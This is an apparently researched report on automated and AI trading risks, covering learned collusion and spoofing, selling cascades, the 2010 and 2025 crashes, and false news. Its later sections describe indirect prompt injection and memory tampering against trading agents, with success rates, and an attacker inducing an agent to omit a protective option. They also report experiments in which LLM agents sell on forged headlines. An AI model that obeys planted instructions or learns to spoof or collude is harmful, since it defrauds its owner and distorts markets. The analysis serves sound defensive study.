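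Investigators can test how a program would act under different market conditions, which they cannot do for a human trader such as Sarao in May 2010. They can copy two firms' programs, force one to trade more aggressively and see whether the other retaliates. This requires access to both programs and a realistic simulated market. The test would miss the learning flaw, which involves no retaliation. To find that, investigators would have to check whether each program was passing up larger, more profitable orders.

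The same test could help with a risk that AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, warned about in April 2026. According to GRC Report's *AFM Urges Strong Human Oversight*, AFM warned that self-learning models with similar data and goals can begin to mirror each other, which may look like collusion although nobody communicated or intended it. Programs that merely respond alike to the same news would not retaliate against each other, whereas the programs in Dou's low-noise market would. Goldstein told Wharton, in *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it. Requiring firms to use different models would therefore reduce the risk AFM describes without ruling out learned collusion. Similar models can also all sell at once, which is dangerous even if none of them colludes.

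### Whether European law falls short

Azzutti's doctoral dissertation in law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), distinguishes four scenarios by how far people are involved. An AI system may be manipulated, as a program reading Sarao's false orders would be. It may cause harm through ordinary automation without anyone intending it, as Knight Capital's router did. People may consciously misuse it, or it may manipulate the market autonomously, like Byrd's learner. The manager who releases a program after watching it spoof in tests falls somewhere between the last two.

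In a draft paper, *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti argues that European enforcement does not deter autonomous manipulation. He draws on the economics of crime, which holds that a trader who weighs only money will obey the law if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If manipulation earns €10 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty must exceed €100 million to deter it. He says learning algorithms lower that chance because abuse may be spread over many national markets and prosecutors usually have to prove a state of mind. He proposes a legal test based on harm to the market instead of intent, more central powers for the EU's markets regulator, and rewards for private "bounty hunters" who expose manipulation.

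His criticism of intent is strongest for criminal cases. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended, so a regulator could fine a firm whose program had learned to spoof. But the directive on criminal penalties requires member states to punish serious manipulation only when it is intentional.

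Authorities can also charge a firm with failing to supervise its trading. Knight paid a penalty for weak controls after an error that nobody intended. JPMorgan paid one for gaps in its surveillance, although its own review found no misconduct by employees. A firm that never checked whether its learning algorithm was spoofing could face a similar charge. Azzutti's points about detection across fragmented markets still apply, because a regulator has to find abuse before it can fine anyone for it.

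Neither approach works well against learned collusion. A speculator that places a small order is not obviously sending a false signal. Competition law depends on finding an agreement or other coordination between firms, and a firm that audits only its own program may find nothing wrong. Azzutti's harm test could cover such cases in principle, but the regulator would have to show what prices would have been under competition. It would also have to decide whether to punish a firm because its program had learned, by bad luck, to trade too cautiously.

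## How automated selling feeds on itself

Programs can harm a market together even when none of them colludes, misleads anyone or makes a mistake. Many programs sell when a price falls, to limit their owners' losses. Their sales push the price down further, which leads other programs to sell. A price fall in which each round of sales triggers the next is called a cascade.

When an error in one program causes trouble, its owner can end it by disconnecting the program. Knight Capital's router had such an error, and it would have kept sending orders whatever happened to prices. In a cascade, every program may be doing what its owner intended, and disconnecting one leaves the others running.

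A justified fall happens when investors learn that an asset is worth less than they thought, and the price then stays down. A cascade usually reverses at least partly, because many of the sellers had no new opinion about the asset's value. This difference is of little use during the fall, when no one can yet see what the price will do afterwards. The two can also combine, as when bad news justifies a fall of 2% and a cascade adds another 2%.

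### A simple model of feedback

Suppose that a fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by a further g%. If some event first lowers the price by p, the sales it triggers lower it by another p × g, the next round lowers it by p × g², and so on. As long as g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total fall is:

p + pg + pg² + … = p / (1 − g)

| g | Falls after an initial 2% | Total fall |
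|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% … | 4% |
| 0.8 | 1.6%, 1.28%, 1.02% … | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.8%, 1.62%, 1.46% … | 20% |

If g is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink. Selling then continues until the sellers run out, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

The value of g depends on how much selling a 1% fall triggers and how far those sales lower the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers sales of $50 million, and selling $100 million lowers the price by 1%. Then g is 0.5. If market makers withdraw, so that selling $100 million lowers the price by 1.6%, g rises to 0.8 even though nobody has a new reason to sell. An initial fall of 2% then becomes a total fall of 10% instead of 4%.

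A supervisor who stops a program can therefore make a cascade better or worse, because g falls if the program was selling and rises if it was buying. The agent that buys $100 of ROAR after every 2% fall lowers g very slightly, while an agent told to sell any share that drops 2% would raise it.

The model treats g as constant, but in real markets it can change from minute to minute as buyers leave and sellers finish.

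### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. The timeline below comes mainly from the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Times are in New York time, an hour ahead of Chicago.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
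| 14:41–14:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 14:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the number that morning; CME pauses trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and starts to recover |
| 14:40–15:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 14:40 |
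| 15:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall |

News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which was hedging shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then raised the volume to 30,000 by trading contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 2,700, even if no new buyer had arrived. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 14:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

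*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the fast traders could not have absorbed that much selling. The paper used CME's trade records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Sixteen of them, the high-frequency traders, bought and sold constantly while holding little, and accounted for about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

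In the minutes before the crash, investors building up or selling off large positions wanted to sell about 30,000 more futures contracts than similar investors wanted to buy. Traders who could buy futures and sell the matching shares bought most of the excess contracts, and their share sales spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price was the same during the fall as on the previous three days, although the slower market makers' behaviour did change. A supervisor who compared a fast program with its own past trading would therefore have had little reason for alarm, even though the same behaviour did more damage when so few buyers were left.

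### What people did during the crash

A person at the fund company chose a selling program with no price limit. According to the CFTC and SEC, the same company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The two days differed in other ways, but they are the closest we have to a comparison of the same seller with and without people placing some of the orders.

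At trading firms, many programs paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators on what worried the staff. They asked whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, and worried about their risk limits and about exchanges cancelling some of their trades. Some feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about. Some firms returned to manual trading but could handle only some of their usual securities, and others withdrew completely.

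These worries were reasonable. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at a penny, and some quotes from the New York Stock Exchange reportedly reached traders up to five minutes late. A firm that bought a share at a very low price and sold something else as a hedge could be left with only the hedge if the exchange cancelled its purchase, and exchanges did cancel trades more than 60% away from the earlier price.

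Human judgement probably did not turn the E-mini around, because it steadied after a five-second pause, which was too short for anyone to verify much. In shares, the checks probably lengthened the fall and then helped end it. Many of the worst share prices came after the E-mini's pause, while the usual buyers were missing. Prices became orderly again once participants had had "time to react and verify the integrity of their data and systems", according to the CFTC and SEC.

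It is hard to say whether the programs would have done better alone. Automatic pauses removed many buy orders before anyone made a decision. Without staff, the programs could have stayed off for longer or restarted on false prices. Traders in the pound faced much the same restart decision in 2016.

Human approval would have helped most with some of the retail orders. Many of the trades at extreme prices came from retail customers' orders, including stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. If the broker then sells at whatever price is available and the buyers have gone, the customer may get almost nothing. A customer asked to approve a sale at 60% below the price ten minutes earlier would probably have refused. A minimum selling price would also have protected the customer, without the need for human approval.

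### Rival explanations of the 2010 crash

Other researchers dispute how much the large sale mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, so other traders must have chosen to buy from it. Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were meant to trade immediately. They also argue that the usual link between E-mini prices and a fund holding the same shares may have broken down, in which case the futures market would have lost some of its main buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues mention these objections, along with work by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found unusual "order-flow toxicity" in the hours before the crash. Order flow is toxic when market makers lose money to traders who know more than they do, which gives the market makers a reason to leave.

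Accounts of the fast traders' role also differ in emphasis. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in their 2011 draft that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders contributed by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of slower participants. The published article puts more weight on the finding that fast traders did not change their behaviour. These conclusions are compatible. CME was more favourable to automated trading, which it said had helped to steady the market, but it earns fees from that trading.

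Navinder Sarao's false sell orders made the order book look weaker that day, and the CFTC later called him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance. But he had used the same program heavily two days earlier without causing a crash, and the fund company had previously sold as many contracts without causing one. In the model, a large sale increases the initial fall p, and missing buyers increase g. A combination of these causes is more plausible than any one of them alone.

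### Forced selling on 10 October 2025

In crypto markets, exchanges force some customers to sell when prices fall. Much of this forced selling happens in perpetual futures, which follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin and never expire. A customer might put down $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. If the price drops by 10%, she loses the whole $1,000, and any further fall is a loss for the exchange.

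The exchange therefore sells her position automatically before that happens, which is called liquidation. Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on liquidation to keep their assets above what they owe traders. A traditional broker may phone a client and ask for more money. But *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that exchanges whose customers hold their own crypto often have no practical way to recover a debt later, so they need rules that work immediately.

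On 10 October 2025 the American government unexpectedly announced high tariffs on Chinese imports. Over the next 24 hours crypto exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, the most ever in a single day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), which cites the consulting firm FTI. Crypto trades around the clock, and the selling was heaviest on Friday evening, London time, after American share exchanges had closed for the weekend.

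One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every position and forced sale. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses these records to estimate the feedback directly. Like g in the simple model, the estimate multiplies the forced sales that a price fall triggers by their effect on the price. The table's amounts for a 1% fall and for $10 million of sales are converted from Garcia Seuma's figures.

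| Time (UTC) | Forced sales triggered by a 1% fall | Price fall from $10 million of forced sales | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $3.1m | 0.10% | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $9.8m | 0.10% | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $58.7m | 0.03% | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $6.8m | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $0.1m | 2.4% | 0.03 |

g peaked at about 0.2, so feedback would have turned an initial fall of 2% into one of 2.5%. On this estimate, most of the damage came from the initial shock and the loss of liquidity, and much less from forced sales causing more forced sales. By the end of the evening, even small sales moved the price a great deal, but few positions were left to liquidate.

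The exchange's own rules also reduced the feedback. A backstop, which takes over failing positions without selling them in the order book, absorbed 63% of the forced sales after 20:50. In the worst minute, the exchange force-sold $641 million of positions, of which only $64 million reached the order book. Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes positions on the winning side to cover losses that the losing side can't pay. It closed about $2 billion of positions this way during the day, with a burst between 21:16 and 21:21, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). This spares the order book, but a trader who held a winning position as a hedge could lose it and still have the losing investment it was meant to protect.

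This estimate of g may be too low. In the worst half-hour, the estimated price impact of forced sales was a third of the previous day's level, even though the impact that Hyperliquid itself quoted rose three- to ninefold on average during the crash. The two measures aren't the same, and the quoted one may mostly reflect minutes outside that half-hour. But with the previous day's price impact, g would have been about 0.6, enough to more than double a fall.

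Garcia Seuma also compares the $644 million of forced sales in the first half-hour with a later total of $733 million, and infers a similarly low g of 0.12. This comparison treats all the forced sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock, so it would miss a cascade that began and ended within that time.

Data from one exchange also can't rule out feedback between exchanges. A forced sale on one lowers the price on others, which may then liquidate their own customers' positions. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation for Binance, a much larger exchange, because it no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma notes in *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

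In this crash, the exchanges followed their rules and everyone could see prices falling, so nobody needed to detect a hidden fault. A customer who was awake could have saved her account by adding money or closing her position before the exchange closed it. She had little time, since 88% of the forced sales on Hyperliquid's order book after 20:50 took place within half an hour. She also had no way to stop the exchange from selling other people's positions.

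### Whether trading agents will sell together

Trading agents might strengthen cascades if they all sold at once, either by copying one another or by separately reaching the same decision. The best-known evidence is about copying, and it is fairly reassuring.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant receives a private signal, shown as a colour, about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little. She also sees what others have traded, then decides what to do. She is herding if she ignores her own signal and follows the market. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four language models and averaged their results:

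| Share of decisions, across versions of the experiment | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Based on their own signal | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Based on others' trades instead of their own signal | about 20% | 0–9% |

When the models ignored their own signal, they traded against the market's direction. They made none of the obvious trading errors that people made.

The models relied too much on their own signals and too little on other people's trades, which also contain information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded when it was profitable, though still not readily. This version may be closer to real trading, because a financial firm would probably tune a model to make money. In another version, the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, and the models made very few rational decisions. Presumably they were following the usual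 meaning of the colours instead of the instructions.

Agents can sell together even without herding, that is, without copying one another. Suppose that 100 agents read the same headline and each has a 60% chance of selling. If their decisions are independent, usually between 50 and 70 of them sell. If they all run on the same model and always respond alike, all 100 sell 60% of the time and none sell the rest of the time. The average is 60 in both cases, but a market that can absorb 60 sales may not be able to absorb 100.

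The Federal Reserve experiment was not designed to test for this. Its participants received private signals, whereas agents in a real market may read the same news. Hansen and Lee do report that their models' answers varied less than people's, in line with earlier work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The models could therefore herd less than people and still act more alike. This also explains why economists reach such different conclusions about AI's effect on markets. Henning and colleagues gave models full information about an asset's expected income and found that the models priced it close to its real value, which suggests fewer bubbles. Danielsson and Uthemann consider how fast AI systems respond to a shock and expect more intense crises. Agents could price assets sensibly in calm times and still all sell within the same minute after bad news.

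Similar decisions don't always make a fall worse. Lee and colleagues found that language models tend to prefer large companies and to trade against recent price moves. If many agents buy after a fall, they lower g, but a shared instruction to cut losses raises it, so customers' instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. Agents that all sell on a headline mainly make the initial fall larger, and only those that respond to the price fall itself feed the cascade. The models in the Federal Reserve study, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for the agents now in use.

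Central banks have started to study similar decisions directly. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios (*Project Logos*, 2026). The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are partners. The project will compare these models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It had no results at launch. Because the project studies how managers divide up a portfolio, it may be more useful for understanding sell-offs over days or weeks than crashes lasting minutes.

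For now, retail agents control too little money to move the whole market. The $250 million or so in Robinhood's agent accounts is about an eighth of what the fund company's program sold in 13 minutes in 2010. The danger is greater in small companies' shares, where far smaller sales can move the price. If thousands of customers ask their agents for little-known AI suppliers and the agents find the same few companies, the agents could also all try to sell those shares on the same day.

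Human approval could slow such a sell-off even if the customers knew nothing useful about the companies. Some would approve a sale at once, others later, and a few would refuse or miss the request. The sales would then arrive over hours instead of seconds, giving buyers time to appear. But approval would also delay purchases, including those by agents that would otherwise have bought during the fall. Customers can also panic together, and news of a crash may lead many to approve their agents' sales at once.

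## False news and attacks on trading agents

Trading agents that all sell on the same headline will do so even if it is false, so anyone who can plant a false headline can trigger the sale. The planted headline is a hostile input, meaning false information that someone feeds to a trading program to make it trade badly. The owner still controls the program, and it may follow her instructions perfectly, but it acts on false information. In a takeover, someone else controls the program, or the account or computer it trades through, and uses it for their own purposes.

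A spoofer also misleads programs, but he does it by placing orders, and whether these are false depends on what he intended. A news report makes a claim about the world outside the market, such as an explosion at the White House, which someone can check. It then matters who checks it and how long the answer takes to reach the people and programs that are trading.

### The hacked Associated Press account

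On 23 April 2013 a hacker broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) gives the movements of the Dow Jones, an index of 30 large American companies. The other times come from *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (ABC News, 2013) and the Associated Press (2013).

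| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:07 | The false report appears |
| 13:08 | The Dow stands at 14,697 |
| 13:10 | The Dow reaches 14,549, a fall of 1% |
| 13:12 | AP announces that someone has hacked its account and that the report is false |
| 13:13 | The Dow has rebounded |
| about 13:22 | Twitter suspends the account, after about 4,000 retweets |

The S&P 500, a broader index, fell 0.93%. According to International Business Times, Reuters calculated the loss as $136.5 billion by applying that percentage to the companies' total value of about $14.6 trillion. Investors who held their shares recovered their losses within minutes. Those who sold near the low did not, and the people who bought from them made matching gains.

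The people best placed to check the report did so quickly. AP's staff knew they had not written it. Julie Pace, AP's White House reporter, told the journalists waiting for the daily briefing that it was false, according to The Washington Times (2013), and the press secretary, Jay Carney, had just been with the President. AP publicly corrected the report five minutes after the tweet. The Dow had already begun to recover by then, so some investors must have bought before the correction, perhaps because they doubted the report or had heard an earlier denial.

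A program could also have checked AP's news wire, which supplies other media. The report never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Real news can break on social media first, so a missing wire story doesn't prove that a tweet is false, but it is a good reason to wait.

If an agent had asked its owner at 13:08 to approve a sale and she had opened the message at 13:15, she would have avoided the loss without knowing anything about the White House, because by then the report had been denied and the price had recovered. A supervisor who reacted at 13:08, and needed just over two minutes to telephone someone and stop her program, would have stopped it near the bottom. If the report had been true, the owner who replied at 13:15 would have sold later and probably for less.

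Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, blame automated systems for acting on a single unverified headline. They offer no trading records to support this, and people could also have read the tweet and sold in two or three minutes.

### A bank's trading terminal

In February 2015 attackers used malware to trade dollars and roubles in the name of Energobank, a regional Russian bank. The bank hired the security company Group-IB to investigate. The attack lasted 14 minutes, according to Group-IB's *Analysis of Attacks Against Trading and Bank Card Systems*.

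Accounts differ on the size of the attack. Group-IB's report describes more than $400 million of trades and an exchange rate that swung between 55 and 62 roubles to the dollar, compared with a normal range of 60 to 62. WeLiveSecurity (2016), a site run by the security company ESET, reports more than $500 million of orders and a range of 55 to 66. The dollar amounts may differ because not every order becomes a trade.

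The Russian central bank and the Moscow Exchange discovered the attack when they analysed the day's trading, according to Fortune (2016), but they were too late to prevent the losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Shifted Ruble Exchange Rate* reported that Energobank claimed 244 million roubles, or about $3.2 million, for its losses. The attackers do not seem to have made any money, and Group-IB suggested that they may have been practising for another attack.

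The evidence for a takeover is fairly good but comes mostly from interested parties. ESET also helped with the investigation, and both companies sell malware protection. Energobank had an interest in blaming hackers rather than a careless trader. The central bank found no evidence of market manipulation, and the exchange denied that anyone had hacked its systems. Both statements are consistent with the malware account, because the attackers went through the bank's computers and apparently did not profit from the price swing.

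Fourteen minutes is long enough for a dealer to notice orders that she did not place. An automatic price limit could have rejected them sooner, since Insurance Journal (2016) describes the orders as at "non-market rates". Requiring a person to approve the orders would have helped only if that person used a different device, because malware that controls a computer may also be able to click "approve".

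### When a message takes over an agent

An attacker can take over a trading agent without breaking into a computer, by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The attack works if the agent follows those instructions as though they came from its owner. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Recent models resist hidden instructions better than older ones, but none is immune. In LivePI, a test cited by Wang and Saxena, these attacks succeeded in about 11% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test did not involve trading, and a broker's own safeguards might lower these rates. Filters that look for hidden instructions don't stop forged headlines, because the headlines contain no instructions.

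An attacker may also plant false information in the notes an agent keeps for later use. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after it reconstructed past events from old conversations, with no attacker involved. If someone tampered with such notes, the losses could look like bad luck for weeks.

A customer who approves each order might notice a purchase she never asked for. She would have more trouble with options, because she would have to notice that an order was missing. Robinhood opened options trading to its American customers' agents in July 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. Suppose an agent expects a share to hold its value. It sells a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the option's buyer chooses to sell. For protection, it buys another put that lets it sell them at $95 each. It receives a net $1 a share for the pair, so the most it can lose is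 $400. If an attacker gets it to leave out the second option, the possible loss rises to about $9,900, even though the agent's opinion of the share is the same. Wang and Saxena analyzed what could happen but did not attack any options agent.

### Whether a trading bot can be defrauded

American prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of luring trading bots into a trap in April 2023 and taking $25 million from their owners in 12 seconds. The bots traded on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and made money by buying just before other users did and selling to them at a higher price.

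A jury could not agree on a verdict in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* describes the criminal case as over.

Prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots' owners and other participants in the network. According to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*, the defence relied partly on the idea that "code is law", meaning that a transaction is within the rules if a system without a central authority lets it succeed. The defence also pointed out that the brothers had promised the victims nothing.

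Clarke's reasoning was narrower than "code is law". Wire fraud, the main charge, requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. She found that the bait transactions contained no promise to anyone. The brothers had also sent false data to intermediary software, but according to BTC-Echo, she held that this did not influence the software because it never checked the data. She called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", as Protos' *Code is Law* reports, and did not rule on whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed another crime.

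So she did not rule that defrauding a bot is impossible. Her reasoning seems to leave room for fraud when software checks a statement and accepts a forgery, but it gives less protection to owners whose bots don't check at all. In May 2025, the same court had overturned the conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had exploited a crypto platform called Mango Markets, on similar grounds. It found that prosecutors had not proved a false statement or a sufficient link to New York, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025).

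The ruling may matter little for agents that trade shares. Clarke stressed that the transactions did not take place on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. A forged press release about a listed company is also plainly a false statement, and an agent that sells because of the release has been influenced by it. But a later prosecution would have come too late to help the owners of the Ethereum bots, and a person watching would have had only 12 seconds, too little time to step in.

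### What published trading agents lack

Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University used one checklist to examine 15 designs for trading agents from academic papers. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to answer. None described an agent that both recorded where a news item came from and looked for a second source before acting on it.

Seven of the designs have an official code release, and none of these releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions may fail in the situation it was meant for. One paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that are missing from its code. Two releases run code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it, so in the worst case a malicious news item could let an attacker take over the computer.

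The best-known design, TradingAgents, has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even with the fastest settings, it took more than four minutes to reach a decision. A person could review the order in that time, but during the 2013 hoax the price would have fallen and recovered before the agent reached a decision.

These are research prototypes, and none of the seven releases can send orders to a broker until someone adds that function. Whoever adds it can also add limits. A control may exist even if the paper doesn't describe it. Wang and Saxena had an AI model do much of the code audit, and its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. They did not test commercial products such as Robinhood's.

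### Three models and five false reports

Wang and Saxena tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash react to false news. They gave each model 300 shares and a short description of the market, then asked it whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the 324 trials per model included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold without it if the price had just dropped sharply and its position was already losing money. Luna and DeepSeek still usually sold when the researchers replaced the investigation in the report with a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the company's forecast.

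The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a forged press release from 2000 that cost Emulex, a technology company, $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. The others were the 2013 AP tweet, a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly, and a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon.

| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
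|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with "the President" in place of Obama's name | almost always held | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | almost always held | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Gemini sold on the AP tweet in only 28% of decisions when Obama's name was left in. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognized the event, since changing one name made it sell again. Tests on famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look far more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

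### Whether a model's doubt can replace a human check

Luna's caution would have protected its owner from the false AP tweet in 2013. It chose to hold in 318 of its 324 decisions on that tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those answers it wrote that the news needed confirmation.

But Luna had no more confirmation of the SEC investigation or the Emulex press release. It usually sold on the first and always sold on the second. Whether it questioned a report seems to depend on the kind of story. It questioned dramatic public events but mostly accepted ordinary bad news about a company, so an attacker who knows this can simply write ordinary bad news.

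An agent may also doubt a report without being able to check it. Carney could deny the report because he had just seen the President. Luna had only a few lines of text and could not look anything up. An agent with a search tool could check faster than its owner, though in the first few minutes it might find only copies of the same false report.

An agent that doubts a report can still give someone else time to check it. If Luna holds and asks its sleeping owner for confirmation, the delay helps her if the report is false but may cost her money if it is true. Wang and Saxena's experiment can't show how often the delay would lose money, because all of its headlines were invented or came from known hoaxes, so a model that believed nothing would have done perfectly.

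Human approval does not always protect against false news either. A customer whose agent asks to sell after a false report of an accounting investigation may approve the sale because she believes the report too. Her review helps only if she consults another source or takes long enough for a correction to appear. Customers differ from one another, though, whereas every copy of DeepSeek in the experiment sold in response to the SEC headline.

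### Hundreds of agents in a small market

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market to see what happens when many such agents own the same share. The share is worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, buying or selling with the probabilities that the researchers had measured. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. Ten minutes into the simulated hour, the false SEC report reaches about 93% of the agents.

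The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Crash rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

The rate of selling explains much of this. If 93% of 400 agents sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second. The value traders will buy that many only when the price is about $5.80 too low, which is already a crash. Two hundred agents sell half as many, enough to push the price down by about $2.90. These 200 agents still cause crashes because the simulated market becomes less liquid as prices become more volatile. In simulations without that feature, 200 agents never crashed the market, while 400 still did so every time.

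With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6%, and the agents' owners lost about 5% compared with simply holding. An attacker who had bet on a fall beforehand would have made money without controlling any of the agents.

In the feedback model, the false headline mainly increases the initial fall, while the DeepSeek agents' selling after price falls raises g. These agents therefore made falls worse even without an attacker. When an outside seller caused a fall of 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it to 17.3%. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, did not deepen the fall.

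### Source checks, halts and stop-losses

The researchers tested three controls. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without any input from the model. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

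| Controls | False headline | Moderate sale by an outsider | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check works perfectly against the false headline because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of headline runs. A weaker check that looked only at who had published a report would probably have let all four historical hoaxes through. The AP tweet, for example, came from AP's account.

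The automatic halt works without checking whether the news is true, but it sometimes stops agents for no good reason, about 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. The pause that American exchanges apply to large shares never started in the headline runs, because the price fell too gradually to trigger it.

Hard limits helped because they stopped the agents without selling their shares. Stop-losses that sold the shares after the same 3% loss set off a cascade that cut the price by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Adding the automatic halt didn't prevent this in the 2010-sized crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. A stop-loss that is sensible for one customer can be dangerous when hundreds of customers set it at the same level.

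A halted agent keeps its owner invested, which could be costly if the bad news is true. In a simulation of this case, the share's real value fell by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled at the new value. But the simulated value fell only once. A real company's value can keep falling until it goes bankrupt, and because a halted agent can't sell, someone else eventually has to decide whether to.

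### How far the simulation reaches

The study is a preprint, and its market is small. Selling $12 million of the share over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, as it might for a thinly traded company. In a market five times as deep, the researchers needed 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. They note that this is equal to 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts.

That comparison makes the danger seem more imminent than it is. Each simulated agent starts with $30,000 in one company's stock, while Robinhood's agent accounts hold about $1,700 on average. Around 26,000 average accounts, all fully invested in the same company, would hold as much as 1,500 simulated agents.

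The agents are also simpler than real ones. Most runs used a table of the models' earlier answers, but a smaller test with live answers from Luna gave similar results. The agents also sell everything in one order. When they split each sale into four, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, but 400 still did every time. Giving the agents five different investing styles had a similar effect, and crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents fell to 4%.

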